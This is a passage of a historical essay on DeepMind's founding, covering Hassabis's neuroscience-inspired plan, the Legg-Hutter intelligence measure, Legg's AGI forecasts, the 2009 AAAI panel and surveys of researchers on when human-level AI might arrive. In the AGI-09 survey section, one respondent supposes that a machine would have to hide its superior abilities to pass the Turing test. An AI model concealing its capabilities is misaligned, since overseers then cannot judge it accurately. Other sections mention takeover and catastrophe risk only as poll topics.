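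The opposite approach is to copy the brain's physical networks in digital form. Its prominent projects were Blue Brain, at the Swiss institute EPFL, and SyNAPSE, at IBM. Hassabis objected to the scale of the task, which he compared to mapping every star in the universe. He also argued that such projects study the wrong level, just as someone trying to understand Microsoft Excel would learn little from watching a computer's transistors.

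The Excel comparison is a good argument against trying to understand intelligence by charting neurons. It is weaker against someone who only wants a working copy, because a faithful copy of a computer would run Excel even if its maker had no idea how spreadsheets work. Against copying, Hassabis has to rely on the argument from scale. He put a figure on it in an interview two days before the talk, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), saying that brain-copying methods were "at least 50 years away" from AGI.

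Hassabis himself proposed studying the brain's algorithms, the general methods by which it processes information, and building machines that use them. He called this the systems level of neuroscience, which Hodson summarized as understanding the brain's software and leaving the hardware aside. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, which shows which parts of the brain are active while a person performs a task, had begun to make such study practical. Researchers at UCL were also recording from single cells. Hassabis did not insist on close imitation, because silicon does not share the brain's constraints and engineers might do better to implement the same method differently.

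As an example, he told the audience that recent studies showed the brain replays experiences during sleep and derives general principles from them. A program could do something similar by storing its experiences and going over them many times, learning a little on each pass. It would then learn more from each experience than if it used it once and discarded it. Hodson points out that DeepMind's programs later learned in much this way, by gathering information about a game and repeatedly replaying that information.

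In the interview, Hassabis said that machine learning had no good way of turning perceptions into abstract knowledge, such as the concept of a city or a sense of an object's height and weight. In the talk, he acknowledged that brain-inspired systems, including Numenta's, were becoming good at perception, but said that nobody knew how to get from perception to concepts. But htmwatch doubted that perception and concept formation were separate problems. It argued that all human knowledge comes from the senses, and that if each layer of a hierarchy represents the world more abstractly than the layer below, enough layers might produce concepts without any further mechanism.

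This disagreement bears on how much the plan needed neuroscience. If the blogger was right, engineers could build larger learning hierarchies and wait for abstraction to appear, but if Hassabis was right, they first had to discover a method that the brain uses and computers lacked. He was relying on neuroscience to supply that method, and it is a young science that is still revising its findings. Hodson mentions that a team of Australian researchers questioned the results of Hassabis's doctorate in 2018, though he adds that this was only a single paper.

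### The Legg-Hutter measure

Hassabis's approach did not include a way to tell whether one machine was more general than another. Legg had been working on that question for several years and gave a talk on "Universal measures of intelligence" at the same Summit. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) had observed that tests designed for people are useless for judging a monkey or a new learning algorithm, and that some human test tasks are trivial for a computer.

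Legg and Hutter set out their alternative at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared definitions by psychologists and found that nearly all of them involve an individual dealing with an environment. Many also mention some kind of success, and learning or adapting, which implies that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts, whether animal or program. The definition lists no particular abilities, and reasoning and memory count only if they help the agent achieve its goals, so a machine could in principle score well with abilities that humans lack.

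Legg and Hutter used reinforcement learning to turn the sentence into mathematics. The agent and the environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. The reward conveys the goal without language, which is useful because, as they remark, explaining a goal does not work well even with a dog or a cat. The agent has to learn from its own experience which actions bring reward.

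Legg and Hutter made the range of environments as wide as they could, including every one that a computer could simulate, as long as its total reward never exceeds one. They then weighted each environment by its complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and the sum runs over all the environments. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. This favours agents that follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits what one has seen. The weighting also keeps the score finite, because the weights add up to no more than one.

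Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 2 and 3. A specialist earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | | **0.25** | **0.375** |

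The generalist wins overall, although the specialist easily beats it in environment A. The specialist cannot improve because it already earns the maximum reward in A. A generalist that earned the same reward in every environment would overtake it with any reward above 0.4.

Like Nilsson's employment test but unlike Turing's test, the score varies by degree, so it can reflect small improvements. Unlike Nilsson's test, it makes no reference to humans. The highest-scoring agent is Hutter's AIXI, which nobody can run. The measure cannot be used directly either, because no procedure can compute K for every environment.

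One of the more serious difficulties is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which Legg and Veness call the "reference machine". In the three-environment example, a different language could make A easier to describe and the others harder, so that the complexities became 1, 3 and 3. The weights would then be 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125, the specialist would score 0.5 and the generalist 0.45, and the ranking would reverse. There is no mathematically correct choice of language. Legg and Veness replied that very powerful agents like AIXI do well whatever the choice, but conceded that it matters for more limited agents, which include every agent anyone can build.

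The paper *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the same objection and adds that the measure is biased towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those of 100 or less, because the weight is already below one part in 10^30 at K = 100. Two machines that differed only in how they handled complicated situations, such as running a hospital, would therefore score almost the same. The formula defines generality clearly, but it would be a poor guide to whether a machine could do people's jobs.

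Legg and Veness tried to make the measure usable. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and let each program act as an environment. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being generated, so the sampling provides the weighting. They discarded programs that ran too long, tested agents in the rest and averaged the rewards. Each program ran twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They thought the ideal reference machine would resemble the real world, giving the most weight to problems an agent was likely to meet there, but such a machine would be far harder to develop.

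### Why many games

A video game fits the reinforcement-learning framework with little adjustment. The picture on the screen is the observation, the player's control is the action and the score is the reward. In 2026 Hassabis said games were a practical place to start because they are self-contained, have clear objectives and let a program practise safely as often as needed. His own background must have helped too.

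None of these reasons explains why one would want many games, but Legg's view of intelligence helps explain it. A program that plays one game perfectly is like the specialist in the table, whose score soon reaches its limit. It can score much higher only by doing reasonably well in more environments. Programmers can't solve this by writing a separate player for each game, because the formula scores a single agent across all of them. That agent has to start each game without knowing how to play well and learn from observations and rewards.

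Legg described a modest version of this before DeepMind existed. In a London talk in October 2009 he discussed MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to Hutter's ideal agent. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that the algorithm had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, mazes in which it could see only its immediate surroundings, and a simple version of Pac-Man. It was being taught draughts, and chess was next. In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that human-level AI would be close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it understood from one to another.

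DeepMind first worked on Atari console games from the 1970s, starting with the simplest, Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth. Its program received only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. The team withheld the ball's position and speed, which the game's code tracks, because a program that relied on them would need a different feed for every game. Hassabis recalls that other researchers were then using reinforcement learning mostly on toy problems such as small grids. The program lost 21–0 every time for what felt to him like six months, though he says it may have been two, and he wondered whether the company was ten or twenty years too early. Eventually the program won a point, and then whole games.

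DeepMind does not seem to have taken the weights in Legg's formula literally. Even if the shortest program for an Atari game were a thousand bits long, the formula would give the game a weight of 2^−1000, and mastering the whole Atari catalogue would leave a machine's score almost unchanged. DeepMind kept the principle that one agent should learn many tasks, but it chose the tasks for their interest to people, a factor the formula deliberately ignored.

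### Legg's forecasts

The talk took place at Birkbeck College on Halloween 2009, before about fifty members and guests of UKH+, a transhumanist group. Wood, who wrote it up two days later, thought the last slide, a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, deserved the most attention. Legg assumed that by then desktop computers capable of a thousand trillion calculations a second would be widely available, and that researchers would have powerful algorithms for learning layered representations and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be working on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktop machines. In Wood's account, a superintelligence might then appear quite suddenly.

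Legg expected AGI to arrive before there was a practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would stay safe for people however intelligent it became. One of Wood's readers suggested that researchers could probably develop such a theory only after they understood AGI, which might be too late. Legg saw the same difficulty when he was asked in 2011 whether safety should come first. He called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because it is hard to make something safe before knowing how it will work. In the same interview Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind to build AGI, named AI as his number one risk for the century.

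Legg (2009), in his yearly review of predictions that December, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He had now tried to work out a full probability distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, but the mean was 2028 because the probability he gave to the 2030s pulled the average later. He was 90 per cent confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that sceptics would deny it when it happened.

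Legg's argument began with computing power. He plotted the speed of the fastest computers over fifty years and expected a billion billion calculations a second by about 2020 and a hundred times that before 2030. He concluded that hardware would probably no longer decide whether AGI was possible, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He looked to the brain for those. Neuroscientists had good evidence that it uses a form of temporal difference learning, a method computer scientists already used. In this method, a learner keeps a running prediction of future reward and corrects it whenever a later prediction differs from an earlier one. When Legg asked experts whether they would understand the brain's reward learning within ten years, they said they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked.

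Legg thought the cortex was the hard part, and he doubted that neuroscientists studying it would be of much use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would instead develop layered models good enough to take its place. At the Summit, Hassabis described a different approach, in which the missing ideas about concepts would come from studying the brain. DeepMind's work on the Atari games was closer to Legg's sketch. It combined a layered network that interpreted the screen with reinforcement learning that chose the moves.

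Readers challenged the forecast at once. Carl Shulman, the first to comment, argued that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other well-informed people expected something else, and named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT as an expert who disagreed strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right", and said that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, which seemed to Legg too speculative to help. He also admitted that he knew very few people who followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together, and that their rough agreement might be a selection effect.

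Shulman made the stronger case in this exchange. Legg gave reasons for expecting AGI fairly soon, but little reason for thinking it had only about a one in twenty chance of arriving after 2036. By 2011 he seems to have become less certain, since he gave the interviewer a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028 and a 90 per cent chance by 2050, assuming no war or disaster intervened. Yet at the end of that year he wrote that his prediction was unchanged.

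Legg has kept to 2028. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, in The Decoder, reports his current estimate and two definitions that the 2009 forecast lacked. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI can do everything human minds can, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

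The year 2028 has therefore held up better than the forecast as a whole. His most likely year has passed, and he still places even minimal AGI in the future. "Roughly human level" in 2009 might have meant either of his present levels. If it meant the full range of human ability, he now expects it later than he did then, in the early 2030s. He has also proposed a test for the minimal level, in which a system would first have to pass all the typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings would then have to search for weak points for months without finding any. Like his 2007 formula, the test penalises a machine that does very well at a few tasks and fails at others, but it draws its tasks from what people do.

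## How AI researchers regarded the goal around 2010

Readers of Legg's blog were the first to object to his forecast. Most established AI researchers probably never saw the forecast, and few wrote down what they thought of the goal that he and Hassabis were about to adopt. The closest thing to an official view came from a panel of AAAI, the American learned society for AI. The panel met eighteen months before Hassabis introduced DeepMind in San Francisco.

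### The Asilomar panel

The society's president convened the panel in 2008, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University as chairs. AAAI's page about the panel lists 25 members, including the chairs, and names 19 who attended a meeting at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. They included Tom Mitchell and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun of Stanford, and Margaret Boden, a British philosopher who had written about AI since the 1970s. None of the AGI conferences' organisers was on the panel, although the society had cooperated with their first full meeting a year earlier.

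AAAI asked the panel to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including the prospect that computers would reach "human-level" abilities of various kinds or surpass people. The panel also had to respond to the fear that people might lose control of such machines. In this context, the society mentioned the statistician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever more capable machines, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had written of a coming Singularity.

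In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman reported on the work of three subgroups in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The subgroup on pace, concerns and control, chaired by David McAllester, reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and most members doubted that it would happen. They were also sceptical about a Singularity and about any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They thought the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the opportunities and problems that ordinary applications would bring. They suggested telling people and organisations that the radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

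Milind Tambe's subgroup took up those challenges, discussing how to protect privacy, hand control smoothly between people and machines, and build systems that can explain their reasoning. Its members also worried that criminals and hostile governments might one day use malware that learns about its victims. David Waltz's subgroup considered ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake. It also considered how people might respond to machines that display feelings they don't have.

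AAAI's page gives Tambe's subgroup the title "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, call it "Shorter-Term Challenges" and give no dates. Their only comment on timing is that AI scientists openly called the pace of their progress somewhat disappointing. They used this to explain why their meeting differed from the one in 1975, when molecular biologists met at Asilomar to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA. The biologists faced an urgent problem, because they had just learned to modify genetic material and had halted some of the research. The chairs chose the same site partly for that association and partly because they thought it a fabulous place to reflect, but they saw no comparable urgency in AI. Some members thought only non-experts felt such urgency, and the chairs mentioned Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming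 film of the same name.

Horvitz and Selman do not give the panel's reasons for its scepticism, or say how many members shared it. Some members wanted further research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its possible forms. This fits poorly with the advice to reassure the public, since it is hard to be confident that an event is unlikely before defining it. Still, members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. The chairs expected a final report to follow, but none appears on AAAI's page about the panel.

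The panel did not judge whether human-level AI was a sound goal. The phrase "human-level" appears in the society's instructions but not in the chairs' report. A member could have thought the goal reasonable and still doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow, much as Jeff Hawkins of Numenta expected intelligent machines but no such explosion. The panel is therefore not evidence that the field had rejected DeepMind's aim.

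Its advice did make the aim more awkward to announce. The chairs named Kurzweil as the best example of the utopian view they wanted to correct, and the next summer Hassabis presented his company at a conference named after the Singularity.

### Fear of being thought a crank

Some of Legg's colleagues apparently did not feel that their reputations were as secure as those of the panel's members. A reader commenting on his December 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, complained that people on an AGI mailing list wasted their time endlessly quarrelling over one another's designs. Legg replied that the list was unrepresentative. Most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet, he wrote, and they also left AGI out of their research papers "for fear of being labelled a crank".

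Legg's remark is the best evidence from the time that the term "AGI" carried a stigma. He made it in passing, before he had a company to promote, to explain why the people arguing online were a poor sample of the field. But he was describing acquaintances, and he didn't name them or say how many there were. If he was right, a search for "AGI" in the papers of those years would miss some of the researchers working towards it.

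Legg has since said that he also kept the term out of his doctoral thesis. Caution can hardly have been his only reason, since he called the thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*, a title sceptics would have disliked just as much. His examiners were also unlikely to object. According to USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the notice of his defence at the Università della Svizzera italiana in Lugano, his adviser was Marcus Hutter, whose ideal agent AIXI was the subject of the thesis. If Legg was worried about readers' reactions, he probably had readers outside that circle in mind.

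Two Oxford philosophers, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, polled researchers in 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explain that they kept "artificial general intelligence" out of their definition because terms already in circulation would associate the questionnaire with certain groups or opinions. A badly chosen word would also cost them replies, so they avoided "human-level", which they thought provoked resistance, and invented the term "high-level machine intelligence". They described the people who pursued general AI directly, usually under the name AGI, as a small minority.

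The worry about cranks was older than the name AGI, and it once applied to the whole field of AI. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that artificial intelligence had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery", and that many critics thought it had already crossed that border (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation). Researchers who had spent decades making the field respectable had reason to be wary of colleagues who revived its early promises.

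Despite the stigma, researchers could raise the subject with sympathetic colleagues, or in print if the editors were willing. Legg wrote in the same post that he had recently given a talk on the Singularity at the Gatsby Unit. Some neuroscientists there had suggested writing a paper with him on what AGI designers could learn from brain research, but he put it off because he was too busy. Nilsson had published his plea for human-level AI in AAAI's magazine in 2005. "Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence", which Goertzel co-wrote, appeared there in 2012. The risk was probably greatest for younger people who still needed jobs and grants from those who were not sympathetic.

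### Polls from 2006 to 2013

Several groups asked researchers when human-level machines would arrive. Each asked different people a different question, and both differences affected the answers a good deal.

In July 2006 Dartmouth College marked the fiftieth anniversary of the original summer project with a conference called AI@50. The audience included prominent AI researchers, the surviving participants from 1956, a few theoreticians and a group of graduate students funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Over three days the organisers polled them on 39 multiple-choice questions, using wireless voting devices. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and published three.

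One question was when machines would first be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence", wording that nearly repeats the conjecture of 1955. Of the 123 voters, 50 chose more than fifty years and 50 chose never. Only nine expected it within 25 years. Kurzweil, who spoke at the same conference, argued that a machine would be able to pass the Turing test within that time.

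The other two questions drew more hopeful answers. Asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, 51 of 110 voters said within fifty years and only 15 said never. Part of the difference must come from the wording. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" may include humour, taste and anything else a voter thinks a machine cannot have, and doubt about any one of these is enough reason to vote never. A voter might also expect scientists to understand the brain long before engineers could build a machine like it. The 41 per cent who voted never therefore did not necessarily think a machine could never do people's jobs.

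The people at the AGI conference in Arlington in March 2009 already thought the goal was worth pursuing. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 of them. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010), a summary for the futurist magazine *h+*, describes the respondents as eleven academics, six of them doctoral students, along with people from companies and independent research groups, an administrator at a nonprofit and a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research. The respondents estimated when a machine would pass the Turing test, match a third-grader (about nine years old), do science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass people altogether.

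*AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, reports that the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. When some participants asked which version of the test to consider, the organisers told them to think of an hour's conversation, since a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery.

The respondents also disagreed about the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science might come before the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass as human. The median dates for a 50 per cent chance of reaching each milestone were 2030 for the third-grade milestone, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for the Nobel Prize.

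The survey asked how much sooner the milestones would come if AGI research received $100 billion a year, although a typing error made the figure $1 billion in some copies. The extra money moved the estimated dates by only a few years. Many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several feared that scholars would turn to moneymaking and administration. Goertzel and colleagues think these answers were sincere, because the respondents stood to gain most from the funding. Several recommended modest grants to a variety of groups, which is closer to the $25 million that Goertzel wanted a year later.

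Goertzel and colleagues concluded that expecting human-level AGI "just around the corner" was "not a fringe belief". They also cited AI@50 and an online survey by the futurist Bruce Klein, who worked at Novamente and the Singularity Institute. Neither supports this conclusion well. AI Impacts notes that Klein's 888 respondents in 2007 were "friends" of an unspecified kind, which makes them a poor sample of the field. At AI@50, fewer than one voter in five expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence within fifty years. The survey in Arlington found that the belief was common, but it was taken at a conference for people who held it. In the journal version of the study, *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) concede that human-level AI then took up only a fraction of the field's efforts.

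In January 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked a similar question at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford. Of those present, 35 people (41 per cent) answered. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) describes this as a small study of a self-selected group. Sandberg and Bostrom also asked whether IBM's Watson would beat the human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the next month. The median estimate was a 64.5 per cent chance, and Watson won easily.

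Müller and Bostrom's own poll was the most ambitious of these. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 replies. The groups were attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI in Thessaloniki, attendees of two AGI meetings in Oxford in December 2012, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which resembles Nilsson's employment test. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine, assuming that science continued without major disruption.

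| Who answered | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, Arlington, 2009 (Turing test) | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 (human-level machine) | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy of AI conference | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI meetings | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek AI researchers | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
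| Müller and Bostrom: most-cited authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: all groups | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The mix of respondents explains much of the overall median of 2040, the figure people usually repeat. The AGI meetings supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was also 2040, whereas the medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom also left out "never" answers, which made up 4 per cent of replies at the 50 per cent level and 16.5 per cent at the 90 per cent level. If they had counted these as very late dates, the median at the 90 per cent level would have been later than 2075.

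The most-cited authors come closest to the established researchers of around 2010, but only 29 of them replied. People who think the question silly are less likely to answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people at random from those in the Thessaloniki and most-cited groups who had not replied, and pressed them by email. Three then replied. Two of these were from the most-cited group, and both expected high-level machines earlier than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that people who had not replied were more sceptical, though they admit the number is too small to be sure. The sample is also biased, because the other 25 still declined, and Dreyfus's attitude would have been more common among them than among people whom an email could persuade.

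AI@50 avoided much of this problem because its organisers polled people who were already in the room. Its pessimistic results therefore carry some weight, even though the question was harder than Müller and Bostrom's. Later surveys also suggest that the medians depend heavily on who is asked and when. In 2022, according to a table kept by AI Impacts, 461 machine-learning researchers gave a median of 2060 for a 50 per cent chance. A year later, 1,714 researchers from a wider set of conferences gave a median of 2047.

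None of these groups shared Legg's expectation of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. The median estimate among attendees at the AGI conferences was 2040, so his date was unusually early even among people who wanted to build AGI.

Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions once high-level machine intelligence existed. The most-cited authors gave a median chance of 5 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within thirty, while the AGI group gave 15 and 90 per cent. The low figures for two years agree with the Asilomar panel's doubts about a sudden explosion, but an even chance within thirty years is less reassuring than the panel's advice to the public. The AGI group also gave a higher average chance of an existential catastrophe, 24 per cent against 8 per cent among the most-cited authors.

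The groups mostly agreed on which methods might contribute most, but 46 per cent of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation, or copying a brain in software, and none of the most-cited authors did. Across all groups, 42 per cent chose algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience, the option nearest to Hassabis's plan. Only cognitive science, which Legg had dismissed as speculative, had more support.

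### The record of past forecasts

In 2010, a researcher had good reason besides reputation to decline to predict human-level AI, because earlier predictions had failed, some of them badly. In 1950 Turing expected machines to be able to think as well as people by 2000. Brooks points out that Turing also estimated the work would take sixty programmers fifty years, which is tiny compared with the work that goes into many software systems today. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until forty years later. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine capable of setting off an intelligence explosion would arrive in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

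Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that people often exaggerate this early optimism. They quote Simon's 1960 remark that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But Simon added that people would keep an advantage in many jobs, including work on rough terrain and face-to-face customer service. In 1970 a journalist at *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

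Even at the height of optimism, the field as a whole was more cautious than its famous members. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in or near the field. About 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32 per cent expected them in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent expected them to take longer. (Müller and Bostrom give lower percentages for the same poll, but theirs add up to 62, so they may be numbers of people.) When asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

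Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from earlier failures. McCarthy, who had been among the optimists, told a reporter in 1977 that success would need conceptual breakthroughs and might take "five to 500 years". The next wave of enthusiasm, in the 1980s, centered on commercial programs for narrow tasks, such as configuring computer orders.

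In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute examined whether later forecasters did any better. They used a database that the institute's researchers had compiled from predictions made since 1950. Of its 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. He and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions by experts with the 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs.

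The experts often disagreed by fifty years or more, and their predictions looked no different from the amateurs'. About a third of the expert predictions, 21 of 62, put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespan they could estimate had chosen a date within five years of their expected death.

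Armstrong and Sotala offer a plausible explanation for the poor record of AI forecasts. Experts develop good judgment when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody had ever built a human-level machine, so forecasters had no such feedback. The kind of work that remains also matters. People can estimate reasonably well how long a job will take if it needs only money and effort, which Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", but not if it needs an insight that nobody has had. Mathematicians, for example, seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Many forecasters used the growth of computing power to predict a date for AI without showing that AI needed no new insight.

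Legg's forecast partly fits this criticism. When he published it, his most likely year was sixteen years away and his mean was nineteen, so both fall in the most popular range. He identified the missing ideas, but his date depended on guessing when someone would have them.

The study has weaknesses. Armstrong decided what many of the vague predictions meant. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of a collection of published forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer had questioned in 2011 and 2012. The resemblance between recent and failed forecasts is also weaker evidence against the recent ones than it seems, because a correct prediction made twenty years in advance looks just like a wrong one until the twenty years have passed.

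Armstrong and Sotala argued that the record of AI predictions justifies much more uncertainty about dates. This counts against Legg's narrow range, and also against the researchers at AI@50 who were sure that human-level AI would never happen. It is a reason not to promise human-level AI by a particular year, but not a reason to think it a bad goal. Many researchers did not separate doubts about the date from doubts about the goal.

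### What the founders remembered

The founders' later accounts are more dramatic than the documents. Legg has said that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe". In a 2023 TIME profile, he said he used to tell DeepMind job applicants how soon AGI might come and what risks it posed, to see how they reacted, "because a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". People who had not applied to work there presumably found it stranger still.

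This agrees with Legg's 2009 comment, so he did not invent the stigma afterwards. But he misremembered some of the details. He told TIME that he had predicted 2028 more than two decades earlier, after reading a book by Kurzweil, and had never changed his mind. But his 2009 post gave 2025 as his long-standing prediction. The difference is small, but the later version makes him look more consistent than he was.

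In October 2024, the month he won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Hassabis told Axios (*DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*) that even his own professors had been sceptical, especially about his pursuing AI in the private sector instead of a university. This was partly an objection to his choice of career, which an academic might have made to a student with any ambitious project. He also said that when he started DeepMind "still nobody was working on it, really". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Goertzel, Voss and the founders of Vicarious were working on it, and the AGI conference had met three times by summer 2010. Hassabis may have meant that nobody with much money or standing was working on it, which is closer to the truth.

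Both men have reasons to remember more opposition than there was. Recruits, investors and journalists prefer a story about a founder who was right when everyone else was wrong, and Hassabis now runs AI research at one of the world's largest companies. People also tend to remember insults better than polite indifference, which may have been the more common response. But there is other evidence for the main claim. Müller and Bostrom, who had nothing to gain from DeepMind's reputation, avoided the term AGI because they expected it to put researchers off.

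Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had both thought him "pretty crazy" for his prediction but no longer did. According to TIME, they had changed their minds earlier in 2023 and now expected human-level AI within five to twenty years. They had dismissed Legg's date, but TIME does not report that they thought the goal itself absurd. In 2009, when a reader asked Legg what to study to follow his reasoning about AGI, he recommended Hinton's and Bengio's papers.

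## How investors, futurists and the press regarded the goal

DeepMind needed money more immediately than it needed the approval of professors. Hassabis looked for it at the 2010 Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute organised and Peter Thiel funded. Thiel had co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook. Hodson writes that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that his lecture was a pretext for getting one minute with Thiel.

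### Thiel's money

According to Millicosm, who follows Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Legg introduced Hassabis at the Summit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder and chief theorist, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Mallaby writes that Hassabis had found out that Thiel played chess as a junior, so he used that minute to talk about chess instead of the business plan. He asked why chess was such a remarkable game, and answered that the bishop and the knight are about equally strong but cover the board so differently that exchanging one for the other creates a lasting tension. Thiel had not thought of chess that way, and he agreed to a proper meeting.

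Hodson, whose interview requests Hassabis refused, noted that Hassabis had never said why he wanted Thiel in particular. Thiel's opinions suggest a reason. At the previous year's Summit, Thiel had said he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. Hassabis did not have to convince Thiel that AGI was possible or worth funding, as he had tried and failed to do with Britain's few venture capitalists.

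DeepMind raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel. According to McDowell, Hassabis told his Stanford audience in 2026 that "the couple of million dollars" was the company's entire funding, but £2 million was worth about $3 million when DeepMind raised it. He may have been thinking of Thiel's share, which was a little over $2 million. He also recalled that the founders took no salary and that the money was running out while their program was still losing at Pong.

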